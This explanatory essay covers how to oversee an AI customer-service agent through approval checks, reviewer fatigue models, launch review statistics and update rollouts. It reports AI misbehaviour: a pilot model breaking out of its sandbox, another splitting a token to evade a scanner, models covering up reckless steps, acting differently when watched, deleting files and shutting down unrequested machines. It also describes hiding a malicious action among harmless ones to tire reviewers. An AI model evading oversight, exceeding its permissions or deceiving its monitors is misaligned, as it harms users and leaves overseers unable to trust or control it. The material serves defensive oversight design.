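Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this check with human approvers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which did no damage if approved.

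The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Early in a session, testers blocked about 17%, but after 50 or more requests they blocked only about 5%. The check's rate did not change with session length. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one side blocked, from which the rest follows:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed |
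|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a company used the check and also asked a person about every command the check allowed, by these figures the person would stop 6 of the remaining 116, raising the total stopped from 937 to 943. A hurried approver therefore adds very little to the check. Hurried approval would also make reviewing card refunds lose money, since at a detection rate of 13.6% each approval saves 54 cents and costs 83 cents.

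The 13.6% may not carry over to the shop. The testers were guarding someone else's practice code, had nothing to lose if it broke, and probably wanted to finish. A developer looking after a real customer database would presumably read more carefully. But even if real stakes quadrupled the human rate, people would stop 54% of the dangerous commands, far fewer than the check would. The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain. It is consistent with the vigilance decrement, but testers who click fast also reach their fiftieth request sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random, so some of the decline may come from differences between testers.

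A more serious gap is that Anthropic does not report how often either the testers or the check raised false alarms in this experiment. Software that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's separate test of an earlier version, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in 10,000 real calls by employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

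The testers' sensitivity (d′) can only be estimated roughly. Ordinary Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission requests. If the testers rejected harmless commands at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8 overall and about 0.2 after 50 requests, which is close to guessing.

Anthropic was also studying its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. It did bring in an outside group, Apollo Research, to attack the check with synthetic examples, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the check. But Anthropic announced the results itself.

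Yan had no such interest and found human approvers much more capable. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Yan described each action in plain language and asked for only 18 decisions, seven of them on overreaching actions, whereas Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much each of these differences helped. Shortening the queue was not enough by itself. In another of Yan's groups, a model screened the actions first and passed on only ten, including all seven overreaching ones, and people still approved 46% of the overreach.

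Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker than the evidence from its experiment. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, and had a model grade how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Anthropic does not report any grading by people. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

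Looking only at flagged sessions can also mislead. If the software flagged 2 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 5 in every 1,000 automatic ones, the rates of serious harm per 1,000 sessions would be 0.13 and 0.12, almost the same. Sessions labeled manual may also contain commands that nobody saw, because by June about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking.

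### Single actions and whole plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect approver would still approve 99.9% of them. The 39% does show that people read plans closely enough to object, though they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach.

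Early objections are useful. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports on 95 failed runs, which a language model read and labelled. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through a run. Restoring the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated. A person who reads the plan has a chance to catch such a fault before it does any harm.

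Approving a plan protects the shop only if the agent follows it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Several judged the agent's work largely by its plan and paid little attention to its intermediate actions. Software should compare the agent's actions with the plan and request approval again when they differ.

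Single actions can also look harmless out of context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information an approver needs may lie outside the action. The shop's agent may change a customer's delivery address and then send a replacement phone. Each step is routine, but together they may deliver the phone to a thief. An approver who sees only the request to send a replacement has no reason to refuse it.

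### How supervision changes with experience

In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that share had passed 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, which typically takes about 45 seconds.

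Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. It therefore argues that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action. Another possible explanation is that people grow complacent because the agent is usually right. Interruptions could still rise if experienced users take on harder tasks that need more correction, which Anthropic acknowledges is possible. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These are mostly problems the user can see. The data don't show how many harmful actions each group let through.

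The best evidence for complacency comes from *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was only slightly lower among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the rest (67%). Developers who gave agents more freedom showed no sign of using more safeguards, as they should have if experienced supervisors were replacing approvals with better methods. They also tended to approve more requests without close review, as did developers who knew of security incidents involving agents and those who worked on safety-critical systems.

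These answers are self-reported and come from a sample that does not represent all developers. Approving without close review is also sensible when the action is harmless. Respondents were somewhat more careful with some actions than others. For access to the internet or outside services, 36% said they often approved without close review, compared with 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

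In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) report that 36 people readily spotted a coding agent's visible failures but confidently missed its silent defects. This suggests that experienced users could be both skilled and complacent. A user who interrupts at the first sign of trouble may be very good at handling visible problems and still miss a refund that looks normal but goes to the wrong account. Better agents could make this worse. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people relax and the remaining failures are harder to notice.

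Testing new and experienced users with the same planted dangerous command would help settle the matter. Until someone runs that test, the shop should not count "a person could step in" as a safeguard. In Wu's survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. But the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched an agent as it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed. Those developers also gave their agents small tasks, which left less to watch, while the shop has 60 sessions an hour, too many for anyone there to follow.

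### A model of a reviewer who tires

Turan's simulated reviewer, who tires as requests pile up, follows a formula for the chance of judging a dangerous action correctly:

**r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))**

Here ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can handle before tiring. Each request beyond C lowers reliability by s, which Turan sets at 0.02, down to a minimum, r_min, of 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to request 25, 80% at request 35 and 20% from request 65 onwards.

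In the simulation, software gives each of the 125 labelled actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to this reviewer. An intermediate threshold works best, because a high one lets dangerous actions run without review, and a low one sends the reviewer so many harmless requests that they are worn out when a dangerous one arrives.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Danger missed at that share | Danger missed if everything is sent |
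|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a simulation, and the advantage of sending fewer requests follows from its assumption that reviewers tire. The actions were also unusually hard, with two-thirds labelled as needing approval or a block, so the 64% doesn't indicate what a real company should send. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early on. The formula also doesn't allow for recovery after a break.

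The model is more useful as a warning about deliberate attacks. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time when the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, but when it sent only 26%, the attack kept failing until the attacker had added about 100. A fraudster could try this on the shop by opening dozens of small, honest-looking refund claims before the fraudulent one. The shop can make this harder by limiting how many requests from linked accounts go to the same approver in a day.

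### What should still reach a person

At the shop's estimate of 1,600 approvals a week, each of its four reviewers would handle 80 a day, well past the point at which Anthropic's testers caught one dangerous command in 20. The sorting reduces that number. Suppose that in a normal week it leaves 60 refunds to a different card, 30 replacements going to an address that changed in the same session, two mass emails and eight cases in which the automatic check has blocked the agent and the agent can find no other way to proceed. That makes 100 requests, or five per reviewer per day.

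With so few requests, approvers can spend longer on each one. If two minutes with the order history open raises their detection rate to 80%, checking a refund to a different card saves $3.20 and costs $1.67. The 100 requests take a little over three hours a week, enough time to read about 17 sessions. The shop could give the requests to its payments staff, who know what a suspicious card change looks like, and keep its 200 session reviews. Approvers need the authority to refuse requests and the time to check them. Passi and Singh warn that without these, approvers are there mainly to take the blame.

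Each approval request should say in plain words what the action will do, such as "Send $640 to a card this customer has never used", and then list the earlier steps that led to it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and uninformative approval requests played a part in 31 of them. Some requests showed only a short command that ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see. In another 80 or so reports, users had switched approvals off, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that requests show whether the action can be undone. It also notes that agents look for another way to get the same result after a refusal. If an approver refuses a refund, the agent may offer store credit of the same value, so the refusal should cover the outcome and not just the tool.

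A large job needs approval at the planning stage and again at a few set points. If the agent is to move 4,000 customers to a new loyalty scheme, a person could approve the plan, check the first 20 accounts, and approve again before the agent emails everyone. Users seem to want this. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones. Of Wu's respondents, 65% wanted a check-in before changes to critical, live or security-sensitive code.

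A person should also see the agent's questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask, so its questions can't replace the fixed list of actions that need approval.

For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves, despite the results of its own experiment. For the shop, these are changes to the price list or payment system. They are rare enough that a person can spend half an hour on each, checking the change in the system itself instead of relying on the agent's description.

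## Reviewing at launch

Some defects are in the agent from its first day. The longer they go unnoticed, the more problem sessions they cause, so the shop has good reason to do much of its reviewing early.

### The argument from timing

Suppose the agent mishandles one unusual kind of refund, which comes up in 0.1% of its sessions, or ten a week. If a reviewer who reads one of these sessions has a 50% chance of noticing the error, the shop needs to review 2,000 random sessions on average to find it, which takes 400 hours. That number is the same in the agent's first month as in its tenth, but the faster the shop gets through the reviews, the fewer customers the error affects before someone finds it.

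| Random reviews a week | Average time to find the defect | Problem sessions by then |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 weeks | 100 |
| 800 | 2.5 weeks | 25 |

Early review spares 75 customers here because it finds the defect sooner, even though it finds no more per hour than later review.

The last column follows from a simple formula:

**problem sessions before discovery = 1 ÷ (d × share of sessions read)**

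At 200 reviews a week, the shop reads 2% of sessions, so a defect spoils an average of 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.02) = 100 sessions before it is found. This average is the same however common the defect is, because a defect that is ten times as common is found ten times as fast.

The shop can therefore also limit the harm by giving the agent fewer customers at first. If the agent handled 1,000 sessions a week and reviewers still read 200, they would read 20%, and the refund defect would spoil only ten sessions before they noticed it. Finding it would still take ten weeks, because the time depends on how many sessions reviewers read. Reading more sessions each week would shorten the wait, so it makes sense to combine a small launch with heavy reading.

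These are averages. One time in 20, the shop would need about 6,000 reviews, which would take 30 weeks at the slower pace and seven and a half at the faster one.

The extra hours at launch also leave fewer for later in the year. The shop can do 10,400 reviews a year. If it uses 2,600 of them in the first five weeks, it has about 166 a week left, and a defect that first appears in the summer will cause about 120 problem sessions before it is discovered, instead of 100. Reading 800 sessions a week at launch prevents up to 75 problem sessions from a defect present from the start. That is worth the 20 or so added later if the agent is new, because its instructions, tools and permissions are all untried, but not if the shop copied the agent unchanged from a sister company doing the same work.

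A slow repair can cancel the benefit of finding a defect early, since the refund defect spoils another 30 sessions if it goes unfixed for three weeks. During the launch, someone on duty should be able to take a tool away from the agent the same day.

### When to step down

The shop can't keep reading 800 sessions a week. To decide when to stop, it can use the rule of three, a statistical shortcut for cases where a search has found nothing.

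If a share p of sessions have problems and reviewers miss nothing, the chance that n random reviews all find no problems is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. After n clean reviews, the shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below 3 ÷ n, which is 1% after 300 clean reviews. The 95% means that if p were really 1% or more, 300 random reviews would all be clean at most one time in 20.

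Reviewers do miss things, so the limit has to be looser:

**p is below 3 ÷ (n × d)**

With a detection rate of 0.5, the same 300 clean reviews only put the problem rate under 2%.

| Problem rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed if reviewers miss nothing | If they miss half | Time at 800 a week, missing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | under a week |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 7.5 weeks |
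| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 | over 14 years |

The bottom row matters most for disasters. If one session in 100,000 ends with the agent sending the whole customer file to a stranger, this would happen about five times a year at 10,000 sessions a week. Ruling it out by review would cost $6 million at $50 an hour. Even if the shop could read every session perfectly, it would have to wait 30 weeks for 300,000 sessions, and it should expect three such disasters in that time. Removing the agent's access to the full file would work much better.

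Completely clean runs will be rare. If 1% of sessions have problems, reviewers reading 800 sessions a week will notice about four problems, most of them probably minor. The shop should apply the rule of three to serious harm, which it hopes never to see, and separately track whether new kinds of defect are still appearing.

The second question has another shortcut, the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of items examined. If 600 random readings have revealed five kinds of defect, two of them only once, the chance that the next reading reveals a sixth kind is about 2 in 600, or 0.3%. When most of the kinds on the list have appeared only once, the list is probably far from complete.

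Both methods need randomly chosen sessions from an agent that hasn't changed, so sessions picked because they looked suspicious don't count. The methods also depend on reviewers recognising the problem. If reviewers catch only one in ten cases of a subtle privacy leak, finding none in 300 sessions shows only that the leak affects fewer than 10% of sessions.

### Why a clean launch is weak evidence

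Drug regulators have long had to approve products after tests too small to reveal rare harm. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010. The agency later took safety action over 71 of them (32%). Three drugs left the market, and the agency issued 61 boxed warnings (the most serious kind on a US drug label) and 59 safety communications. The median time from a drug's approval to its first safety action was 4.2 years.

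The trials behind most approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients experiences a particular harm, its rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 cases among a million users.

The shop's own surprises probably won't take four years to appear. Some drug harms develop slowly, and the regulator needs time to gather reports and act, whereas a refund to the wrong account is an error as soon as it's made. The shop also handles 1,000 sessions in less than a day. But with agents, as with drugs, the people in the trial differ from those who come later. An agent launched in March won't handle Christmas returns until December. Its first customers may be unusually patient or good with computers, and fraudsters may need months to learn how to fool it. Reading more launch sessions won't show how the agent handles kinds of session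 that didn't occur during the launch.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes four exercises in which the company trained models to misbehave and then tested whether its usual audit would expose them. The audit caught the first three models but missed the fourth, which put bugs into code only after working through several sessions with the same memory file. A staff pilot would have missed this behaviour too, because Anthropic's staff weren't using its models in a way that would have triggered it. A new tool could have triggered it later. Anthropic's routine monitoring did detect the bugs once the model began to write them, which is a reason to keep monitoring after launch.

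Another weakness of tests is that the model may realise it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examines models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

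There is less evidence on whether models behave better because they suspect a test. Using tools that read a model's internal state, Anthropic found that test recognition shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic did try to measure the effect by suppressing the model's internal signals of test recognition. The model then became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions, while its tendency to deceive changed little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 likewise reports only modest effects. The published results so far suggest that these models behave somewhat better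 in tests than they otherwise would, but that the tests still have some value.

This is a reason for the shop to trust its own records of real sessions more than a developer's safety scores. A model may also suspect a test during a real refund, but the customer still gets whatever refund it issues. The remaining danger is that the agent behaves well only while it expects people to read its work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. The shop should therefore give the agent the same instructions during and after the launch, with no mention of the extra reviewers.

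### Staged launches at AI companies

The largest developers now let their own staff use a new model before customers do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what the company learned from one such internal pilot of a model built to work alone for very long periods.

In one case, staff had the model try to improve on a public record for training a small language model quickly, and told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The model instead followed the public project's instructions, which asked for results on GitHub. Its sandbox was meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent about an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then posted the results. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for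 using an access token, it split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together as the program ran.

OpenAI's tests before the pilot had missed these failures. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain instructions better over long tasks and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can halt it. OpenAI then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity.

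This is good evidence that a pilot can find what tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions the pilot covered or how many went wrong, and it tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure it had designed them for. One of the supposedly minor misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine if the command hadn't timed out. However, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access.

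Anthropic also released Mythos Preview to its own staff first, and then to a small group of customers. In rare cases, early versions took reckless steps to finish a difficult task and appeared to cover them up. All the severe incidents Anthropic saw came before some of its most effective training changes, but staff were already using those versions heavily, and some outside pilot users had them too. A pilot limits how many people are exposed to an agent, but the agent can still do real damage.

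The same pilot exposed a gap in Anthropic's monitoring. Twice, the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first automatic monitor flagged both exchanges, but a second automatic stage, tuned for more serious dangers, did not pass them on to a person. At launch, nobody yet knows which failures the filters will miss, so people should read some of the sessions that the filters do not pass on. To check its automated graders, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random or by other methods that did not depend on the graders' scores.

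OpenAI has since formalized these stages in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which divides a model's life into research inside isolated systems, use by staff and release to outsiders. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each wider stage. OpenAI considers the move to staff use a large change in risk because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Before release, OpenAI also reviews the alerts from staff use. The shop could likewise review the agent before it gains new powers, as well as before it gains new customers. For example, the agent could start with refunds below $50 and be reviewed again before it handles larger ones.

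A launch review is only useful if reviewers can refuse the launch. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026).

Anthropic is also experimenting with a fixed delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which is work on making AI more capable. How much such a wait improves safety depends on what people do during it. The shop would have an 18% chance of finding its refund defect in two weeks at 200 random reviews a week, and a 55% chance at 800 a week.

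### A launch procedure for the shop

The shop could spread its 2,600 launch reviews over three stages. The last column applies the earlier formula, treating all readings as random.

| Stage | Length | Sessions a week | Readings a week | Problem sessions before a defect comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised pilot | 1 week | 200 | 200 | 2 |
| Limited launch | 2 weeks | 1,000 | 400 | 5 |
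| Full launch | 2 weeks | 10,000 | 800 | 25 |
| Routine running | Rest of the year | 10,000 | About 166 | 120 |

Before the pilot, the shop writes down what counts as serious harm, prepares its seeded cases and names the person who can switch the agent off. In the pilot week, the agent handles 200 real requests, drawn at random from all that week's customers, and an employee approves every refund and message before it goes out. Reviewers then read all 200 records and should expect to find the common faults, such as a misread returns policy. They have a 95% chance of finding a defect that spoils 3% of sessions.

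For the limited launch, the shop should again choose customers at random, because volunteers, though easier to find, would probably be more forgiving and ask for simpler things. Human staff still handle the other 9,000 sessions. Reviewers read 400 sessions a week. They choose 300 at random and 100 because the agent did something hard to undo or the automatic monitor flagged the session.

The full launch needs 160 hours of reading a week, which takes 16 people at two hours a day each, instead of the usual four. Customer-service staff whose work the agent has just taken over are the obvious recruits, since they have the time and their skills are still fresh. Payments staff should read the sessions with refunds, and someone trained in privacy should read those in which the agent looked up or changed personal details. The people who set up the agent should fix the defects, but others should help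 decide what counts as a defect.

Each weekly batch of 800 could hold 600 random sessions, 160 chosen ones and 40 seeded cases, with no labels to show which is which. Reviewers start with the sessions whose effects the shop will soon be unable to reverse, mixed with random ones so that the order doesn't reveal which were chosen. They read everything within a day or two. At the end of each day, they meet briefly with the people who maintain the agent to discuss what they found and decide whether to withdraw a tool overnight.

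The launch ends when reviewers have done 600 random readings in a row without finding serious harm or a new kind of defect, and the shop has repaired every known serious defect and checked the repair. This puts the rate of serious harm under 1%, assuming a detection rate of 0.5. The 80 seeded cases test that assumption. If reviewers catch only a quarter of them, the shop needs 1,200 clean readings instead. A repair restarts the count for the sessions it affects, because it can introduce new defects.

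If the agent hasn't met these conditions after five weeks, the shop should keep reading at the launch rate or go back to 1,000 sessions a week. A date in the sales calendar is a bad reason to move on. Downing and colleagues found that drugs approved close to the regulator's deadline later had nearly twice the rate of safety actions, though this doesn't prove haste was the cause.

An agent can pass launch review and still have serious defects. With the plan's 2,000 random readings, the shop has a 37% chance of missing the refund defect that spoils one session in 1,000, in which case the defect would still be there when the extra reviewers returned to their other work.

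## Reviewing after updates

Suppose two months after the launch, the shop's supplier releases a new version of the language model, the payments team adds a gift-card tool, and the marketing team opens the chat to wholesale customers. The launch review covered none of these updates.

### What counts as an update

| What changes | Example at the shop | Who changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A newer version replaces the old one | Supplier |
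| Settings | The model reasons for less time before acting | Supplier or shop |
| Instructions | A new line tells the agent to keep replies short | Shop |
| Tools and permissions | The agent can issue gift cards, or refund $500 instead of $50 | Shop |
| Surrounding software | A bug deletes part of the agent's earlier reasoning | Supplier or shop |
| Information the agent reads | Someone rewrites the returns policy | Another department |
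| Work and users | Wholesale customers start using the chat | Marketing team, or the customers themselves |

The shop's engineers make only some of these changes and may not hear about the rest. A new version of a model may keep the same name. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August 6 GPT-5.6 Sol ran as a new version in ChatGPT but was still the July version in Codex, the company's coding agent. The shop should ask its supplier for an exact version number, keep that version fixed for as long as the supplier allows, and store the number in every session record.

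### Old habits with new consequences

An agent's harmless habit can become dangerous when the agent gets a new tool. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case where a user gave the model permission to delete three virtual machines. When the model couldn't find them, it picked three others without asking and shut down the work running on them.

Suppose the shop's agent has a similar habit. If a customer gives an order number that doesn't exist, it assumes they mean the most similar order on their account. As long as the agent can only look up orders, the customer notices the mistake and corrects it. Once the agent can cancel orders, the same guess may cancel the wrong order. Launch reviewers could have read dozens of the earlier sessions without finding a problem, so they should log harmless oddities too, and someone can then review them whenever the agent gets a new tool.

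New kinds of work can have the same effect. Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview when staff used the model in complex settings, not in its test suite.

### Failures that followed updates

Google's *Introduction*, the first chapter of its book on running large computer services, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system but doesn't explain how Google arrived at this figure. *Incidents*, one engineer's analysis of a sample of failures, attributes about a third of the impact on customers to changes. The two figures measure different things, and both come from conventional software, so neither is a good estimate for AI agents.

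On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes to training, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good and the few users who tried the update liked it. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from user feedback and internal signals. It began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours, so the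 update was in use for up to five days.

The chatbot Grok failed faster and more visibly. Late on July 7, 2025, its developer, xAI, updated software that supplied Grok's instructions, and the update restored outdated ones. Grok then posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that it noticed the problem the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. xAI tested the instructions piece by piece and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including one that told Grok to reply "just like a human".

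Both of these were chatbots, but updates can make agents worse too. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three updates that made its coding agent worse in spring 2026. The first, in effect from March 4 to April 7, reduced the time the model spent reasoning. The second, from March 26 to April 10, had a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. The third, from April 16 to 20, told the agent to write less. Users noticed the decline, but Anthropic at first couldn't reproduce it in its own tests or staff use. Because the changes affected different users at different times, the complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. These updates reduced quality, not safety, but a safety defect could stay hidden in the same way.

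A more harmful agent case came that summer, after OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.6 on July 9. Within a week, developers were reporting that the model had deleted their files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* repeats Joey Kudish's account on X that the agent finished his task correctly, then started a cleanup he hadn't asked for and deleted files from his home folder. Another developer lost the contents of a live database. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model was usually trying to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. Most cases involved users who had given the agent full access and switched off its protections. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI counted only "a handful" of cases and promised more safeguards. The July version was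 still running in Codex on August 6. The reports don't prove that the update caused the deletions, since the previous model might have made the same mistake with the same access.

These cases show that updates can cause harm, but they don't show how much of an agent's harm comes from updates. Companies tend to explain conspicuous failures, and few people write about an update that went well or a launch defect that nobody found. The shop could estimate the share for its own agent by recording when each defect was introduced.

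### Scoring an update by what it touches

The length of a change doesn't reliably indicate its risk. The Claude Code instruction to write less was two sentences long, and Anthropic later measured a 3% drop in one of its evaluations. The shop could instead score an update by adding up points for what it affects.

| Question | Points if yes |
|---|---|
| Can the agent do something it couldn't do before? | 3 |
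| Is there a new model or model version? | 3 |
| Does the update change an instruction or setting used in every session? | 2 |
| Will the agent get new customers or a new kind of work? | 2 |
| Does it affect refunds, personal data or promises to customers? | 2 |
| Would undoing it take more than an hour? | 1 |

An update that only corrects opening hours scores 0 and needs only automatic tests. If an update scores 2 to 4, the shop reruns old tasks and people read up to 30 of the differences. If it scores 5 or more, people read all the differences and the shop releases the update in stages. The gift-card tool scores 5, and a new model scores at least 5 if the agent handles refunds. The weights are a starting point, which the shop adjusts as it learns which updates go wrong. Some changes can also trigger legal duties, whatever their score.

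Someone other than the person who made the change should do the scoring. Google describes how development teams facing launch reviews learn to have fewer "launches" and more "incremental updates".

### Releasing to a small share of customers

The shop could start by giving the new version 5% of its traffic, or 500 sessions a week. If the update causes problems in an extra 1% of sessions, that adds five problem sessions a week instead of 100. The shop should choose the customers at random, so the two groups are comparable, and keep each customer on the same version. If nothing serious turns up in a week or two, it can move to 25% and then to everyone.

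Having staff try an update first is a poor substitute for reviewing the agent afterwards. Claude Code's memory bug got past Anthropic's code reviews, automated tests and staff use, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle and partly because two unrelated experiments hid it. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version. For any update that might make the agent less capable, it also plans a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which the change runs for a while before it spreads.

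The old version has to stay ready for use throughout. Switching back stops new errors, though it doesn't recover refunds the agent has already sent.

### Why comparing problem rates takes too long

An obvious way to judge an update is to read random sessions from both versions and compare their problem rates. Suppose repairs since the launch have cut the shop's problem rate to 0.5%, and an update raises it to 1.5%. The number of readings needed is approximately:

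**readings per version = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] ÷ (b − a)²**

Here a is the old problem rate and b the new one. The factor 7.85 sets the power (the chance of detecting the rise) at 80% and the chance of a false alarm at 5% if nothing has changed. With a = 0.005 and b = 0.015, the answer is about 1,550.

| Problem rate rises from 0.5% to | Readings per version if reviewers miss nothing | If they miss half |
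|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,670 | 9,380 |
| 1.5% | 1,550 | 3,120 |
| 3% | 430 | 870 |

At 200 readings a week, 1,550 readings of the new version would take the shop's whole review capacity for nearly eight weeks. The old version would take the same time again unless the shop already had enough random readings of it. If every customer had the new version during those eight weeks, it would cause almost 800 extra problem sessions. At a detection rate of 0.5, the shop would need even more readings.

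Large developers use software for comparisons like this. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content in 0.07% of ChatGPT responses, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. An 80% chance of detecting a rise that small would require grading about 185,000 responses from each model, even with OpenAI's looser 10% false-alarm limit. OpenAI didn't adjust for testing many categories at once, so at that limit, about two of every 20 categories would appear to change by chance alone.

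### Rerunning old tasks on both versions

The shop can learn much more from each reading by giving both versions the same tasks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the basic method. Researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last response and have the new model write its own. Software then checks the new responses for both known and new kinds of misbehaviour.

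Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, checked such forecasts against the models' behaviour after release, using about 1.3 million conversations. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times as common or as rare, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with seven for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, because many rates had barely moved. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst was 21 times too low. The method is therefore better at detecting large changes than at measuring small ones, which suits the shop's purpose.

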